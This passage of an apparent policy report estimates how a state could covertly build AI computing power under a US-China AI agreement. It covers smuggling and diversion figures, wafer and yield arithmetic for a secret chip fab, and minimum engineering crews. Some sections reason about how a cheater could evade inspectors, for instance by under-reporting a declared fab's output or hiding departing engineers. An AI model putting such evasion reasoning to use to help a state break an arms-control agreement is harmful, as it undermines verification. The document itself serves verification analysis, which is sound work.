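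### How the agreement changes what matters

*AI 2040*, a scenario and policy proposal that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes how much computing power a secret AI project might have. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million at the start of 2029. About half of the world's computing power goes to AI research and development, so the covert project has about 0.5% as much as the declared research effort.

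A supplement called *Covert AI Projects* estimates how many chips China could divert if it started a year before the deal. Assuming both sides are competent, the 80% confidence range for what China could divert before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e out of 200 million. The group's median estimate was about 1.5 million H100e, three times what the covert project has in the scenario.

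These percentages are judgements, since no state has yet had such a deal to prepare for. The world total may also be too low. If the stock keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 200 million H100e in early 2028, and the same percentages would mean more chips in 2029. If the deal came today, 0.1% to 1.4% of the current 65 million H100e would be 65,000 to 910,000.

In the *AI 2040* scenario, the covert project advances slowly because computing power drives AI progress and the declared projects have hundreds of times as much. A secret fab that made 10,000 H100e would add only 0.005% to the world's stock. Even 100,000 would be only a fifth of what the covert project already has. A state would need something like the largest target to improve its position much.

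Scher and colleagues' treaty, by contrast, would forbid anyone from doing large training runs, so a state with 10,000 hidden H100e would have no lawful competitor at the scale it could reach. An agreement that also dismantled much of the chip supply chain would make a small hidden stock even more valuable, because other countries could not quickly build a larger one. How much a small secret fab matters therefore depends mostly on how much computing power everyone else keeps and is allowed to use.

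### Why a cheater might not make chips at all

Even a state with its own chip industry would probably find it easier to divert chips it already has or smuggle more in than to build a secret fab. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China, 660,000 H100e, is more than six times the target of 100,000, and smugglers passed that target within about two years.

Epoch AI reached that figure by estimating the same flow from the export side and from the Chinese side. For the export side, it collected indictments and investigative reports from 2024 and 2025, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100e were diverted or went missing. It discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up, assuming that investigators and journalists find about a quarter (range 10% to 80%) of what is diverted. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number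 of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer, which gave about 700,000.

The share of smuggling that goes undetected is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI chose its detection rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it says it cannot tell from the evidence whether 10% or 80% is closer. Averaging the results from the two ends also raised the median of the combined estimate and narrowed its range.

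Other analysts have reached similar totals. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the Center's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

The alleged smuggling cases alone are large. US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations, and some of the hardware may never have reached China. But if the Supermicro accusation is roughly right, that one scheme moved more computing power than a secret fab with the middle target would produce in three years.

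A government might also have trouble finding chips that nobody smuggled. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which tried to trace 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners and matched 15.7 million to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

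Chinese companies bought most of the smuggled chips for their own work, and selling them inside China is legal, so the smuggling does not mean that a government already has 660,000 chips hidden away. To use them in a secret project, the state would have to take them from many owners and keep those owners quiet. The smuggling also developed when nobody tracked each chip from the factory onwards. If an agreement required that tracking, a cheater would be left mainly with the chips it had hidden before the agreement began.

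### When a fab would still be worth having

A hidden stock ages while a fab keeps producing, which is the usual reply, but ageing alone is a weak reason to build a small fab. Suppose a state has hidden 500,000 H100e and 5% of them fail each year (an invented rate). It loses 25,000 H100e in the first year. A secret fab that made 100,000 over three years would produce about 33,000 a year, little more than enough to replace the failures. At that rate, the fab would take 15 years to make as much as the state had hidden.

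Chips also lose value as newer ones are made. If the world's stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a hidden stock that began as 3% of it would be less than 0.1% after three years. But a small fab with a fixed output would fall behind nearly as fast. If an agreement stopped the growth, the hidden stock would keep most of its value until the chips wore out.

The stronger reason to build a fab is that a state can start one after it has lost the chance to divert chips. A government might join an agreement in good faith, put its chips into monitored data centres, and change its mind five years later. Or it might plan to cheat from the start and have its hidden chips found. In either case, removing chips from the monitored data centres would set off an alarm, and foreign suppliers would be reporting every sale. A domestic fab could get around both problems if the state could obtain the machines and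 materials to run it.

So a secret fab is probably a cheater's second choice. It matters more the better an agreement accounts for existing chips and the longer the agreement lasts.

### From chips to wafers

How large a fab the state would need depends on how many working dies it gets from each wafer. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

n = πd² / (4A) − πd / √(2A)

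Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. This overcounts, because rectangular dies don't fit neatly into a circle. The second term subtracts an estimate of the incomplete dies at the edge, which is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die.

If fatal flaws fall on the wafer at random, with a defect density of D₀, the yield is:

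y = exp(−A × D₀)

(D₀ is different from D, the number of working dies in the earlier formula for the crew.) A is in square centimetres here. A die twice as large has twice as many flaws on average, so the yield falls exponentially as the die grows.

The next step is to multiply the number of working dies by the computing power of each one and by the packaging yield, the share that survive being joined to memory and sealed into a finished chip:

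H100e per wafer = n × y × computing power per die × packaging yield

The dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, its most capable AI chip in 2025, are about 665 square millimetres each. For dies of that size on a 300-millimetre wafer, the first term gives 106 dies and the second removes 26, leaving 80. If 40% of them work, each working die is worth 0.4 H100e, and 70% of the working dies survive packaging, a wafer yields 80 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 9 H100e. The fab would have to start about 31 wafers a month to make 10,000 H100e in 36 months, 310 a month to make 100,000, and 3,100 a month to make a million.

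### What Huawei's chips suggest

Published figures for the 910C support most of these inputs but suggest a lower yield. Epoch AI reports that the chip has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Cottier and Bye rate the chip at 0.76 H100e, or 0.38 per die. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites a lower estimate from researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. Each die would then be worth 0.30 H100e, and about a quarter more wafers would be needed.

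The yield comes from CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early 2025 report. According to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, the report put SMIC's 7 nm yield at about 20% and said that 50,000 wafers a month at this yield could produce 400,000 910C chips. This matches the formula exactly, since 80 dies per wafer at a 20% yield give 16 working dies, enough for eight chips. The calculation leaves out packaging losses.

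Under the yield formula, a 20% yield corresponds to about 0.24 fatal defects per square centimetre, and a 40% yield to 0.14. SMIC's yield may well have improved since early 2025, while a new crew's would probably be lower at first. None of these sources gives a packaging yield, so 70% is an assumption. If it were 90%, the fab would need about a fifth fewer wafers.

With a 20% yield and 0.38 H100e per die, a wafer produces 4.3 H100e. The fab would have to start 65 wafers a month to reach the smallest target, about twice as many as in the first example.

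Huawei has since moved to smaller dies. Epoch AI says the new Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas the 950 is expected to depend much more on SMIC. Somala and Bye rate the new chip at half an H100, or 0.25 H100e per die.

A wafer has room for 143 of these smaller dies, and at a defect density of 0.24 about 38% of them would work, giving 54 working dies instead of 16. Each does about a third less computing, but together they provide 9.5 H100e, more than twice as much as a wafer of the larger dies. This assumes that SMIC makes both with the same defect density.

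| Die and defect density | Yield | H100e per wafer | Wafer starts per month for 10,000 H100e | For 100,000 | For 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example, 665 mm², 0.14 per cm² | 40% | 9.0 | 31 | 310 | 3,100 |
| Ascend 910C, 0.24 per cm² | 20% | 4.3 | 65 | 650 | 6,500 |
| Ascend 910C, 0.48 per cm² | 4% | 0.85 | 330 | 3,300 | 33,000 |
| Ascend 950, 0.24 per cm² | 38% | 9.5 | 29 | 290 | 2,900 |
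| Ascend 950, 0.48 per cm² | 14% | 3.6 | 77 | 770 | 7,700 |

Doubling the defect density squares the yield, so the lower a fab's yield already is, the more extra wafers it needs. For the 910C's large dies, yield would fall from 20% to 4%, and the fab would need five times as many wafers. It would need 2.6 times as many for the 950's smaller dies, and 2.5 times as many in the first example, where 40% of the dies worked.

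A secret fab would therefore have good reason to make small dies. On the same assumptions, a die of 200 square millimetres would give about 16 H100e per wafer if its computing power shrank in proportion to its area. But the state would have to package and connect twice as many dies as with the Ascend 950. More of the work would happen outside the fab, and the finished computers would probably run less efficiently.

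The minimum crew depends on the low wafer counts that a competent state could plausibly achieve, which for the Ascend 950 are roughly 30, 300 and 3,000 wafer starts per month. These could be too high, because the yield formula is somewhat pessimistic for AI chips. Real flaws tend to cluster, which leaves more dies undamaged than random scattering would. Designers can also switch off a faulty part of a die and use the rest, and Wccftech describes the 20% as the yield of fully functional chips.

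The counts could also be too low, because they assume the fab makes saleable-quality dies from the first month. If the crew spent two of the three years getting the process to work, the fab would have to start about 90, 900 or 9,000 wafers a month in the remaining year. It would also need test wafers, which in a very small fab could outnumber the wafers meant for chips.

### Beside a commercial fab

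The two smaller targets need very few wafers by commercial standards. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and better at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Thirty wafers a month is 0.05% of the 2026 estimate, 300 is 0.5%, and 3,000 is 5%.

Fabs move 300-millimetre wafers around in sealed boxes that hold 25, so the smallest target needs little more than one box a month. If each wafer has to pass through a photolithography machine 70 times, 30 wafers would need 2,100 passes, which a machine that handles 100 wafers an hour could finish in less than a day. The machine would be idle for the rest of the month, but the fab would still need it, along with at least one of every other kind of machine the process requires.

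The largest target, a million H100e in three years, would be a substantial industrial project, requiring 333,000 H100e a year. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, or 750,000 H100e at about half an H100 each. The think tank IFP's estimate is lower, and it expects China's output in 2026 to be only 1% to 2% of American production. Feith, in *AI American Dream*, quotes IFP's estimate for Huawei as the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or between 155,000 and 400,000 H100e at 2.5 each. Depending on the estimate, a secret fab with the largest target would therefore need to produce between a bit less than half and about twice as much computing power a year as Huawei is expected to produce in 2026.

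Huawei's output also provides a rough check on the wafer calculation. Its 1.5 million chips contain 3 million dies. On the assumptions above, that would take about 22,000 wafers a month if they were all 910C dies and 6,600 if they were all for the 950. SemiAnalysis put the need at 20,000 wafers a month at most, close to the upper end. (It says that these would produce millions of dies per month, which is probably a slip for millions per year. Even if every 910C die worked, 20,000 wafers would hold only 1.6 million.)

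The covert project in *AI 2040* diverts 500,000 H100e. To make that many instead, a state would have to start about 1,500 wafers a month for three years. Making the 660,000 H100e that smugglers may have brought into China would take about 1,900 wafers a month over the same period. Either fab would be small by commercial standards, but the state would have to hide a much larger operation than one that starts a single box of wafers a month.

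Because so few wafers are needed, it is also easier to under-report a declared fab's output, which Baker raised as an alternative to building a secret one. If SMIC's records left out wafers equal to 1% of its 2026 capacity, or 600 a month, those wafers could become about 200,000 H100e in three years. To rule out the target of 100,000, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.5% of the wafers and check that dies recorded as scrap really were scrap. Unless they could do that, a state would have little reason to build a secret fab for fewer than several hundred wafers a month.

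## How many engineers a very small advanced fab needs

To reach the target of 10,000 H100e, a secret fab would start about 30 wafers a month, while commercial fabs start tens of thousands. A company would lose money on an advanced fab a thousandth of that size, so analysts have no real example to study and must estimate the minimum staff. They could scale down from the staffing of large fabs and pilot lines, or list the jobs in a tiny fab and add them up.

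Adding up the jobs gives about 120 engineers and 80 technicians for the smallest target, and hardly more for 100,000 H100e. For 1,000,000 H100e, it gives about 185 engineers and 165 technicians. Scaling down the staff of large fabs gives several hundred engineers even for the smallest target, but many of them do work that a secret fab could drop. A reasonable range for the smallest target is 45 to 265 engineers.

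### What commercial fabs employ

CSET's *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High-Skilled Foreign Talent* (Hunt, 2022) uses a figure of 3,000 workers per logic fab, one that makes chips for computing rather than memory, to estimate how many people new American fabs would need. It does not give the capacity of such a fab. The figure comes from Boston Consulting Group's *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2020), which describes a 5 nm fab with about 3,000 employees and a capacity of 35,000 wafers a month, or 8.6 employees for every 100 wafers of monthly capacity.

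This fab is a hypothetical benchmark, meant to be typical, that the consultants used to compare costs between countries. They also describe a 65 nm fab for analog chips, with about 3,000 people and 40,000 wafers a month, or 7.5 employees per 100 monthly wafer starts. That is nearly as many people per wafer, even though the 65 nm process is several generations older. Hunt similarly notes that the chipmaker GlobalFoundries created 3,500 jobs with a fab in Malta, New York, that is not at the leading edge. A state that settled for an older process could find experienced engineers more easily, but it would probably need almost as many.

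Most of the 3,000 are not engineers. Scientists and engineers make up 39% of the American fabrication workforce, according to *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026), the CSET study of job postings mentioned earlier. Technicians and operators make up nearly half, and most of their jobs require no more than a high-school diploma.

Engineers and software developers are 36% of the workforce in Hunt's industry data, but the data also cover makers of simpler electronic components, so the share is probably higher in the most advanced fabs. Hunt suggests that engineers may make up half the staff at the leading edge, because almost half of TSMC's employees had at least a master's degree in 2018. A fab with 3,000 employees would therefore have roughly 1,200 to 1,500 engineers.

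TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, had 3,000 employees when one fab was in production, according to Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025). Industrial Info's *TSMC's Phoenix Fab 21 Expansion Strengthens US Semiconductor Manufacturing* puts that fab's output at 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, which means 10 to 30 employees per 100 monthly wafer starts. This is more than in the benchmark fab, partly because production was still growing. The first fab was still increasing its output in July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*), and the second was due to receive its machines only at the end of that year. Some of the 3,000 employees may have been preparing for the second fab.

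Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025) reported that a little more than half of the 3,000 were American hires and the rest were Taiwanese. Even TSMC, the world's most experienced chipmaker, apparently wanted a large group from home, not just newcomers, to start one new fab.

### Why headcount does not shrink with output

If staff shrank in proportion to output, the benchmark ratio of 8.6 employees per 100 wafer starts would give a fab with 30 wafer starts a month fewer than three employees. Three people obviously can't run several hundred process steps. The small-crew argument used a formula that avoids this mistake by separating fixed staff from variable staff:

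N = F + v × W

N here is the fab's total staff, not only its engineers. As before, F is the fixed staff, v is the extra staff for each wafer start, and W is the number of wafer starts per month.

TSMC's figures for Arizona fit this formula well. It had 3,000 employees there with one fab running. When it announced the second fab, TSMC (2022) expected the two to employ 4,500 people and make more than 600,000 wafers a year. It now expects 6,000 direct jobs from the first three fabs, so each added fab means 1,500 more people. In the two-fab plan, each fab makes about 25,000 wafers a month, so v is 1,500 / 25,000, or six people per 100 monthly wafer starts. Subtracting 1,500 people for the first fab from the initial 3,000 leaves 1,500 for F.

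We can check the formula against fabs that were not used to fit it. For the benchmark fab, which makes 35,000 wafers a month, it gives 3,600 employees, compared with the consultants' figure of 3,000. The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus plans to start at 6,000 wafers a month and expects to have 1,000 to 2,000 employees by 2027. For that capacity, the formula gives about 1,860.

Intel's plans fit less well. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) gives 3,000 new workers each for a pair of Intel fabs in Arizona and a pair in Ohio. The Arizona pair joins four older Intel fabs, which may already have most of the fixed staff, but Ohio has no older Intel fabs. If the Ohio pair had the same capacity as TSMC's first two fabs, a v of 0.06 would account for all 3,000 workers, leaving F at zero.

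So v is probably about right, but F could be far from 1,500. Companies announce round numbers, and TSMC's come from different years. More importantly, all of these fabs start thousands of wafers a month, so extending the line down to 30 wafers a month is a long extrapolation. Taken literally, the formula gives a crew of about 1,500 for the smallest target, about 585 of them engineers if the share is 39%. But those 1,500 include people who recruit staff, deal with customers, keep the accounts and prepare the next process.

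The size of commercial fabs is also weak evidence of how small a fab can be, because their owners choose a profitable size. For example, CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* puts the smallest cost-effective fab for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, at 100,000 wafers a month. A state that didn't care about cost could build a smaller one.

### What small sites suggest

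Rapidus is the most useful small case because its whole fab is new and its early staffing is public. The company is trying to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido using a process from IBM. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, reported that around 150 Rapidus engineers were operating more than 200 machines in April 2025, when the company was about to start its first trial wafers.

Those were roughly the machines Rapidus would need for commercial production. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets 2nm mass production in 2027* says the 2 nm line requires more than 200 tools, and that the company plans to begin with 6,000 wafers a month and later reach 25,000. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* reported that Rapidus had connected more than 200 tools by June 2025, including its EUV lithography machines. About 150 engineers were therefore enough to operate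 a complete advanced line at very low output.

In July 2025, DIGITIMES cited a much higher estimate from the market research company Omdia, which said Rapidus was producing about 7,000 wafers a month. That would be more than Rapidus plans to make when commercial production begins, and only months after its first trial wafers. The figure is more likely to be the capacity of Rapidus's machines than their actual output.

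However, being able to operate the machines doesn't guarantee working chips. In November 2026, Rapidus was reportedly still struggling to produce working SRAM, a fast memory built into almost every processor that chipmakers often use to test a new process (Shilov 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). It had made working individual transistors, but apparently could not yet combine them into memory cells. So 150 engineers could start a line, but it was still unreliable 19 months later, even with a larger staff.

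In other ways, Rapidus needs more people than a secret fab would. Its 2 nm process is harder than the 7 nm-class process that SMIC already runs, and the company has to adapt it for customers. James (2026) counted 60 potential customers in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. Rapidus engineers also worked in shifts around the clock to speed up development. The Government of Japan expected the plant to involve several hundred engineers from Japan and abroad by the time it opened (*Technology for semiconductors*, 2024). A secret fab that copied a working process might manage with fewer, though it would have less help from foreign equipment makers.

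Other small sites are worse comparisons. imec in Belgium and the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York State both have advanced research lines, but many companies send engineers there to develop processes, so a headcount would mix the people who keep the line running with researchers who would have no role in a secret fab. These lines also don't have to make the same product thousands of times, as a secret fab would.

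SkyWater's Minnesota fab and Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico do make finished chips in modest numbers. SkyWater's fab uses processes of 90 nm and older on 200-millimetre wafers, and Sandia makes radiation-resistant chips for nuclear weapons, also on old processes. Their transistors take fewer and less exacting steps to make than those in a 7 nm accelerator die, so their staff numbers would understate how many specialists a secret fab needs. But both sites also work on many different products, which takes extra people. It's hard to tell which effect is larger, so neither site helps much in estimating F.

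### Adding up the jobs

The other method starts from the work. A 7 nm-class process has roughly nine kinds of step that need their own specialists:

- photolithography
- etching with plasma
- cleaning and etching with liquids
- depositing insulators and other thin films
- depositing metals
- ion implantation
- heat treatment
- polishing
- measurement and inspection

This grouping is coarse. *Warfighter Advantage* (Achilleiou, Beltz and colleagues, 2025) mentions 50 types of sophisticated tool for making next-generation chips, so each group covers five or six types on average. One process engineer and one equipment engineer for each of the nine kinds of step would already come to 18 people.

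Other engineers, including the yield engineers, work across the whole line. Integration engineers make sure the steps work together, for instance that the heat from one step doesn't ruin a layer from an earlier one. The fab also needs people to look after the photomasks, test the finished wafers, maintain the software that tracks and moves wafers, and keep the air, water and gases clean.

The number of people needed for each post depends on the hours it must be staffed. An engineer who studies test data can work during the day, so that post needs one person. A post that must be staffed at all hours needs about five, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee is on the job for perhaps 1,750 of them, after holidays, illness and training.

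In the central case, the fab runs around the clock, but most engineers work days. Each kind of step has three daytime process engineers, for a total of 27. Another ten process engineers fill two round-the-clock posts and handle problems anywhere on the line. Each kind of step also has two daytime equipment engineers, and three round-the-clock posts bring the equipment team to 33. The software and facilities teams each have five people on day work and one round-the-clock post.

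A fab needs more night cover from technicians than from engineers, because technicians handle breakdowns. The central case has ten round-the-clock posts for technicians who work on the machines and four for those who look after the building. Another ten technicians work days on measurement, masks and testing.

The low case is a fab that copies a proven process and works one shift. It has two process engineers for each kind of step, and some of its equipment engineers cover two kinds of machine. The only technicians on duty at night are those who run the building's air, water and gas systems, which can't be shut off. In the high case, each kind of step has five process engineers and three equipment engineers during the day, plus one process engineering post and one equipment engineering post staffed around the clock. That fab also makes its own photomasks.

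| People for the smallest target | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process engineers | 18 | 37 | 90 |
| Equipment engineers | 12 | 33 | 72 |
| Integration engineers | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| Yield engineers | 4 | 10 | 25 |
| Mask and test engineers | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Software and facilities engineers | 6 | 20 | 30 |
| **All engineers** | **46** | **117** | **264** |
| Technicians | 20 | 80 | 220 |

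The post counts are judgements, and someone who has run a fab might change any of them. They leave out guards, cooks, managers who aren't engineers, and everyone who builds the plant, supplies its machines or packages the chips.

Software and facilities engineers could come from other industries, as could most of the technicians, so hiring them need not leave a gap in a count of chip engineers. In the central case, about 100 people with skills specific to chipmaking would remain, and workforce accounting might reveal their absence.

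### The crew for each target

The larger targets require more wafers, so their staffing estimates must include v × W. TSMC's plans gave a v of 0.06 for all staff, which means 6 extra staff for every 100 wafer starts a month. If 39% of the extra staff are engineers and 48% are technicians, that adds 2.3 engineers and 2.9 technicians.

The shift pattern may have to change too. With the earlier figures of 70 photolithography passes per wafer and 100 wafers an hour, 30 wafers a month take 21 hours, which fits easily into one shift. The middle target's 300 wafers take 210 hours, but a 40-hour week provides only about 173 hours a month, so the low case needs a second shift. At 3,000 wafers, photolithography takes 2,100 hours, enough to keep three machines busy day and night. The fab should probably have four or five to allow for maintenance, and even the low case would have to run around the clock.

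The low and central cases use 30, 300 and 3,000 wafer starts a month. The high case uses 90, 900 and 9,000, the rates the fab would need if it spent two of its three years getting the process to work. All figures are rounded to the nearest five.

| Target | Low: engineers | Low: technicians | Central: engineers | Central: technicians | High: engineers | High: technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
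| 10,000 H100e | 45 | 20 | 120 | 80 | 265 | 225 |
| 100,000 H100e | 55 | 40 | 125 | 90 | 285 | 245 |
| 1,000,000 H100e | 125 | 145 | 185 | 165 | 475 | 480 |

In the central case, making a hundred times as much computing power takes only about one and a half times as many engineers, because almost all the engineers needed for the smallest target are fixed staff, required at any level of output. A state that can hide enough engineers to make 10,000 H100e can therefore probably hide enough to make 100,000. The larger fab would still need more materials and electricity, which inspectors might notice.

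This also means a verifier can't infer a fab's output from the number of missing engineers. About 120 engineers could be making ten times as many chips as the verifier assumes, or no usable chips.

### How far to trust the estimates

For the smallest target, adding up the jobs gives about a fifth as many engineers as extrapolating from TSMC's figures. Part of the difference is work a secret fab can skip, such as adapting the process for many customers. TSMC also has to reach high yields quickly, because every lost week costs it a lot of money. But the list of jobs could also be missing some work. People who estimate a project from a list of tasks usually forget some, so the true minimum is more likely to be above the central case than below it.

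Rapidus is a closer comparison. Its 150 engineers were working on a harder process, with more machines, than a secret fab with the smallest target would need, but they had not yet made a working product. Their number is a reasonable check on the central estimate of 120 engineers, and it makes a crew of 600 look too large for a line that starts one box of wafers a month.

The low case is hard to believe for the largest target because each of its 270 engineers and technicians would have to account for about 11 wafers a month. The benchmark fab produces about 13 per engineer or technician, if they make up 87% of its staff, but it is nearly 12 times as large and can spread its fixed staff over far more wafers. A small fab with a secretly assembled crew would be unlikely to come so close to that rate.

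For the smallest target, the low case is possible but slow. If a wafer needs 800 hours of processing and handling, it would take about five weeks in a fab that runs day and night, but 20 weeks in one that works 40 hours a week. On the 40-hour schedule, the crew could finish only seven batches one after another in three years, and it would learn from each mistake very late.

The number of engineers depends most on night cover. If the fab always had a process engineer and an equipment engineer on duty for each of the nine kinds of step, it would have 18 round-the-clock posts, which take 90 people. In the central case, these engineers fill only five such posts and have to deal with machines outside their own specialty. A state could also demand 60-hour weeks, which would reduce the 90 people to about 60, though tired engineers would presumably make more mistakes.

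The number of daytime specialists for each kind of step is the next most important input. One more process engineer and one more equipment engineer for each kind of step would add 18 people. The number of specialists needed depends largely on how much development remains. A crew that moved together from a working fab, with its recipes and the same models of machine, could be near the low case, while one that had to invent part of the process would probably be nearer the high case. AI could reduce the number if it took over much of the analysis.

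For the small targets, yield and die size affect the number of engineers much less than the number of wafers. If the smallest fab had to start 90 wafers a month instead of 30, it would need only one or two more engineers. For the largest target, going from 3,000 wafers a month to 9,000 would add about 140 engineers in the central case, bringing the total to around 325.

### Losing a specialist or a machine

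All of the smaller crews may be too small to keep a fab running. In a commercial fab, colleagues can take over when an engineer leaves, and when a machine breaks, others can process its wafers. In a fab with a skeleton crew, either event might stop production. If that happened often, the real minimum would be much higher.

A process engineer and an equipment engineer for each of nine kinds of step, plus integration and yield, make 20 specialties. If the fab had one person in each, and each person had a 5% chance per year of leaving, dying or becoming too ill to work, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least one specialist in three years would be 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The 5% rate is invented, and a state could probably reduce departures by refusing to let people go.

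A second person in each specialty helps a lot, but how much depends on how long it takes to replace someone. TSMC sent some of its first Arizona hires to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months of training, according to GPEC's *TSMC hires first recruiting class of 250 employees*. Karsten and Koslosky cite an industry survey in which engineers new to semiconductors typically needed one to two years of extra training. If a replacement takes 15 months, there is about a 25% chance that at least one specialty will have both people missing at once during the three years. With three people in each specialty, the chance that all three are missing at once falls to about 2%.

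A state with its own advanced fabs could replace people faster. If it could bring in an experienced engineer within three months, two people per specialty would leave only about a 6% chance of a complete gap. But each replacement would be another departure from a declared fab, with less time to disguise it. A state without such fabs would have to keep more people in reserve from the start. The low case includes only one equipment engineer for some kinds of machine, so it is not a realistic minimum for that state.

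Losing every specialist of one kind wouldn't always stop the fab. A recipe that works can keep working for a while without the engineer who wrote it, and a colleague may know enough to keep the process within its limits. The loss is most serious while the process still has problems that nobody understands.

Broken machines can stop production even if no one leaves. With one machine of each of 50 types, and each machine working 90% of the time, all 50 would be working at once only 0.5% of the time. But a wafer needs only one machine at a time, and at 30 wafers a month most machines stand idle anyway. If a repair takes two days, wafers usually just wait, although some may spoil if they wait between certain steps.

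Long breakdowns are more dangerous. Suppose each of the 50 machines has a 2% chance per year of a failure that takes six months to repair, perhaps because the part comes from a foreign supplier. The chance of at least one such failure in three years is again about 95%. Each failure could stop the whole line for a sixth of those three years.

To guard against breakdowns, the state could keep spare parts or buy a second machine of the types most likely to fail. Neither measure adds many engineers, since one equipment engineer can look after two similar machines when both are mostly idle. But the state would have to obtain more machines and parts, which would give governments that track sales of chipmaking equipment more chances to notice.

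## How long a small crew takes to reach usable yield

A crew of about 120 engineers may be enough to run every machine in a small fab, but it could still spend years making scrap. When a new line starts, few of its dies work. The crew must repeatedly process wafers, test them, find out why dies failed, trace the cause to a step, and change that step. Chipmakers call this loop yield learning. TSMC's job description for yield engineers in Arizona covers most of it, including designing experiments and working with the engineers responsible for each step.

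### Why few wafers mean slow learning

Each round of the loop is slow because a wafer spends weeks in the fab. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design and manufacturing, cites industry figures from 2021 of about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. If a crew waited for each batch to finish before trying its next change, it would get 13 full rounds in three years at 12 weeks each, but only seven at 20 weeks. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) lists slower yield learning among the consequences of taking longer to finish each wafer.

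A very small fab might have a shorter cycle time. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) defines cycle time as processing, waiting and transport, and wafers wait mostly because other wafers are ahead of them. In a fab that starts 30 wafers a month, most machines stand idle. With 800 hours of processing and handling, as assumed earlier, a wafer would take about five weeks if the fab ran day and night, which allows about 30 rounds in three years. Engineers can also learn something before a wafer is finished, by measuring it straight after a step or sending test wafers through only part of the process.

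The bigger problem is that each round gives so little data. Suppose an engineer changes one step for half the wafers in an experiment and leaves the other half alone. If yields vary from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of s, and each half has k wafers, the standard error of the difference between the halves is:

SE = s × √(2/k)

A difference of less than about twice the standard error could easily be chance. If s is 10 percentage points (an invented figure), a fab that uses all 30 of a month's wafers for one experiment can detect only improvements of more than about 7 points. With 300 wafers it could detect 2.3 points, and with 3,000 wafers 0.7 points. A crew that had already fixed its worst problems might be looking for gains of 2 points at a time. Confirming one such gain would take about 400 wafers, or 13 months' production at 30 a month.

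Rare faults are also hard to catch at low volume. A fault that ruins one wafer in 200 would appear about once every seven months in the smallest fab, but 15 times a month in one that starts 3,000 wafers monthly.

Having only one machine of each type makes the data harder to interpret. Yield engineers often find a faulty machine by comparing wafers that went through different machines, as in the earlier example of the badly etched wafer edges. They can't do this if every wafer goes through the same etching machine. But the crew also doesn't have to make several machines of the same type behave alike, which takes a lot of work in a large fab.

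The crew could get more data by starting more wafers. At 100 wafers an hour and 70 passes per wafer, one photolithography machine could handle nearly 250 wafers a month on a single shift, if no other machine were slower. Starting that many would take about five more engineers, by the earlier estimate of 2.3 per 100 additional wafer starts. But the fab would use about eight times as much silicon, chemicals and gas, which might make its purchases easier to notice.

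### How high the yield has to be

Since a state can accept an unprofitable yield, the crew may not have to learn much. At a yield of 38%, the earlier estimate for dies the size of the Ascend 950's, a wafer produces 9.5 H100e. At 5%, it would produce about 1.25, so the fab would need nearly eight times as many wafers to match that output.

| Target | Wafer starts per month at 38% yield | At 5% yield | Extra engineers at 5% yield |
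|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 29 | 220 | 5 |
| 100,000 H100e | 290 | 2,200 | 45 |
| 1,000,000 H100e | 2,900 | 22,000 | 450 |

For the smallest target, a crew could therefore accept a very low yield and still need only a few more engineers. The fab might not need more machines, since 220 wafers a month would fit within one shift on a single photolithography machine. For the middle target, the same yield would require several times as many machines of some types. For the largest target, the fab would have to start wafers at more than a third of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity in 2026, which would be very hard to hide.

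### What SMIC has achieved

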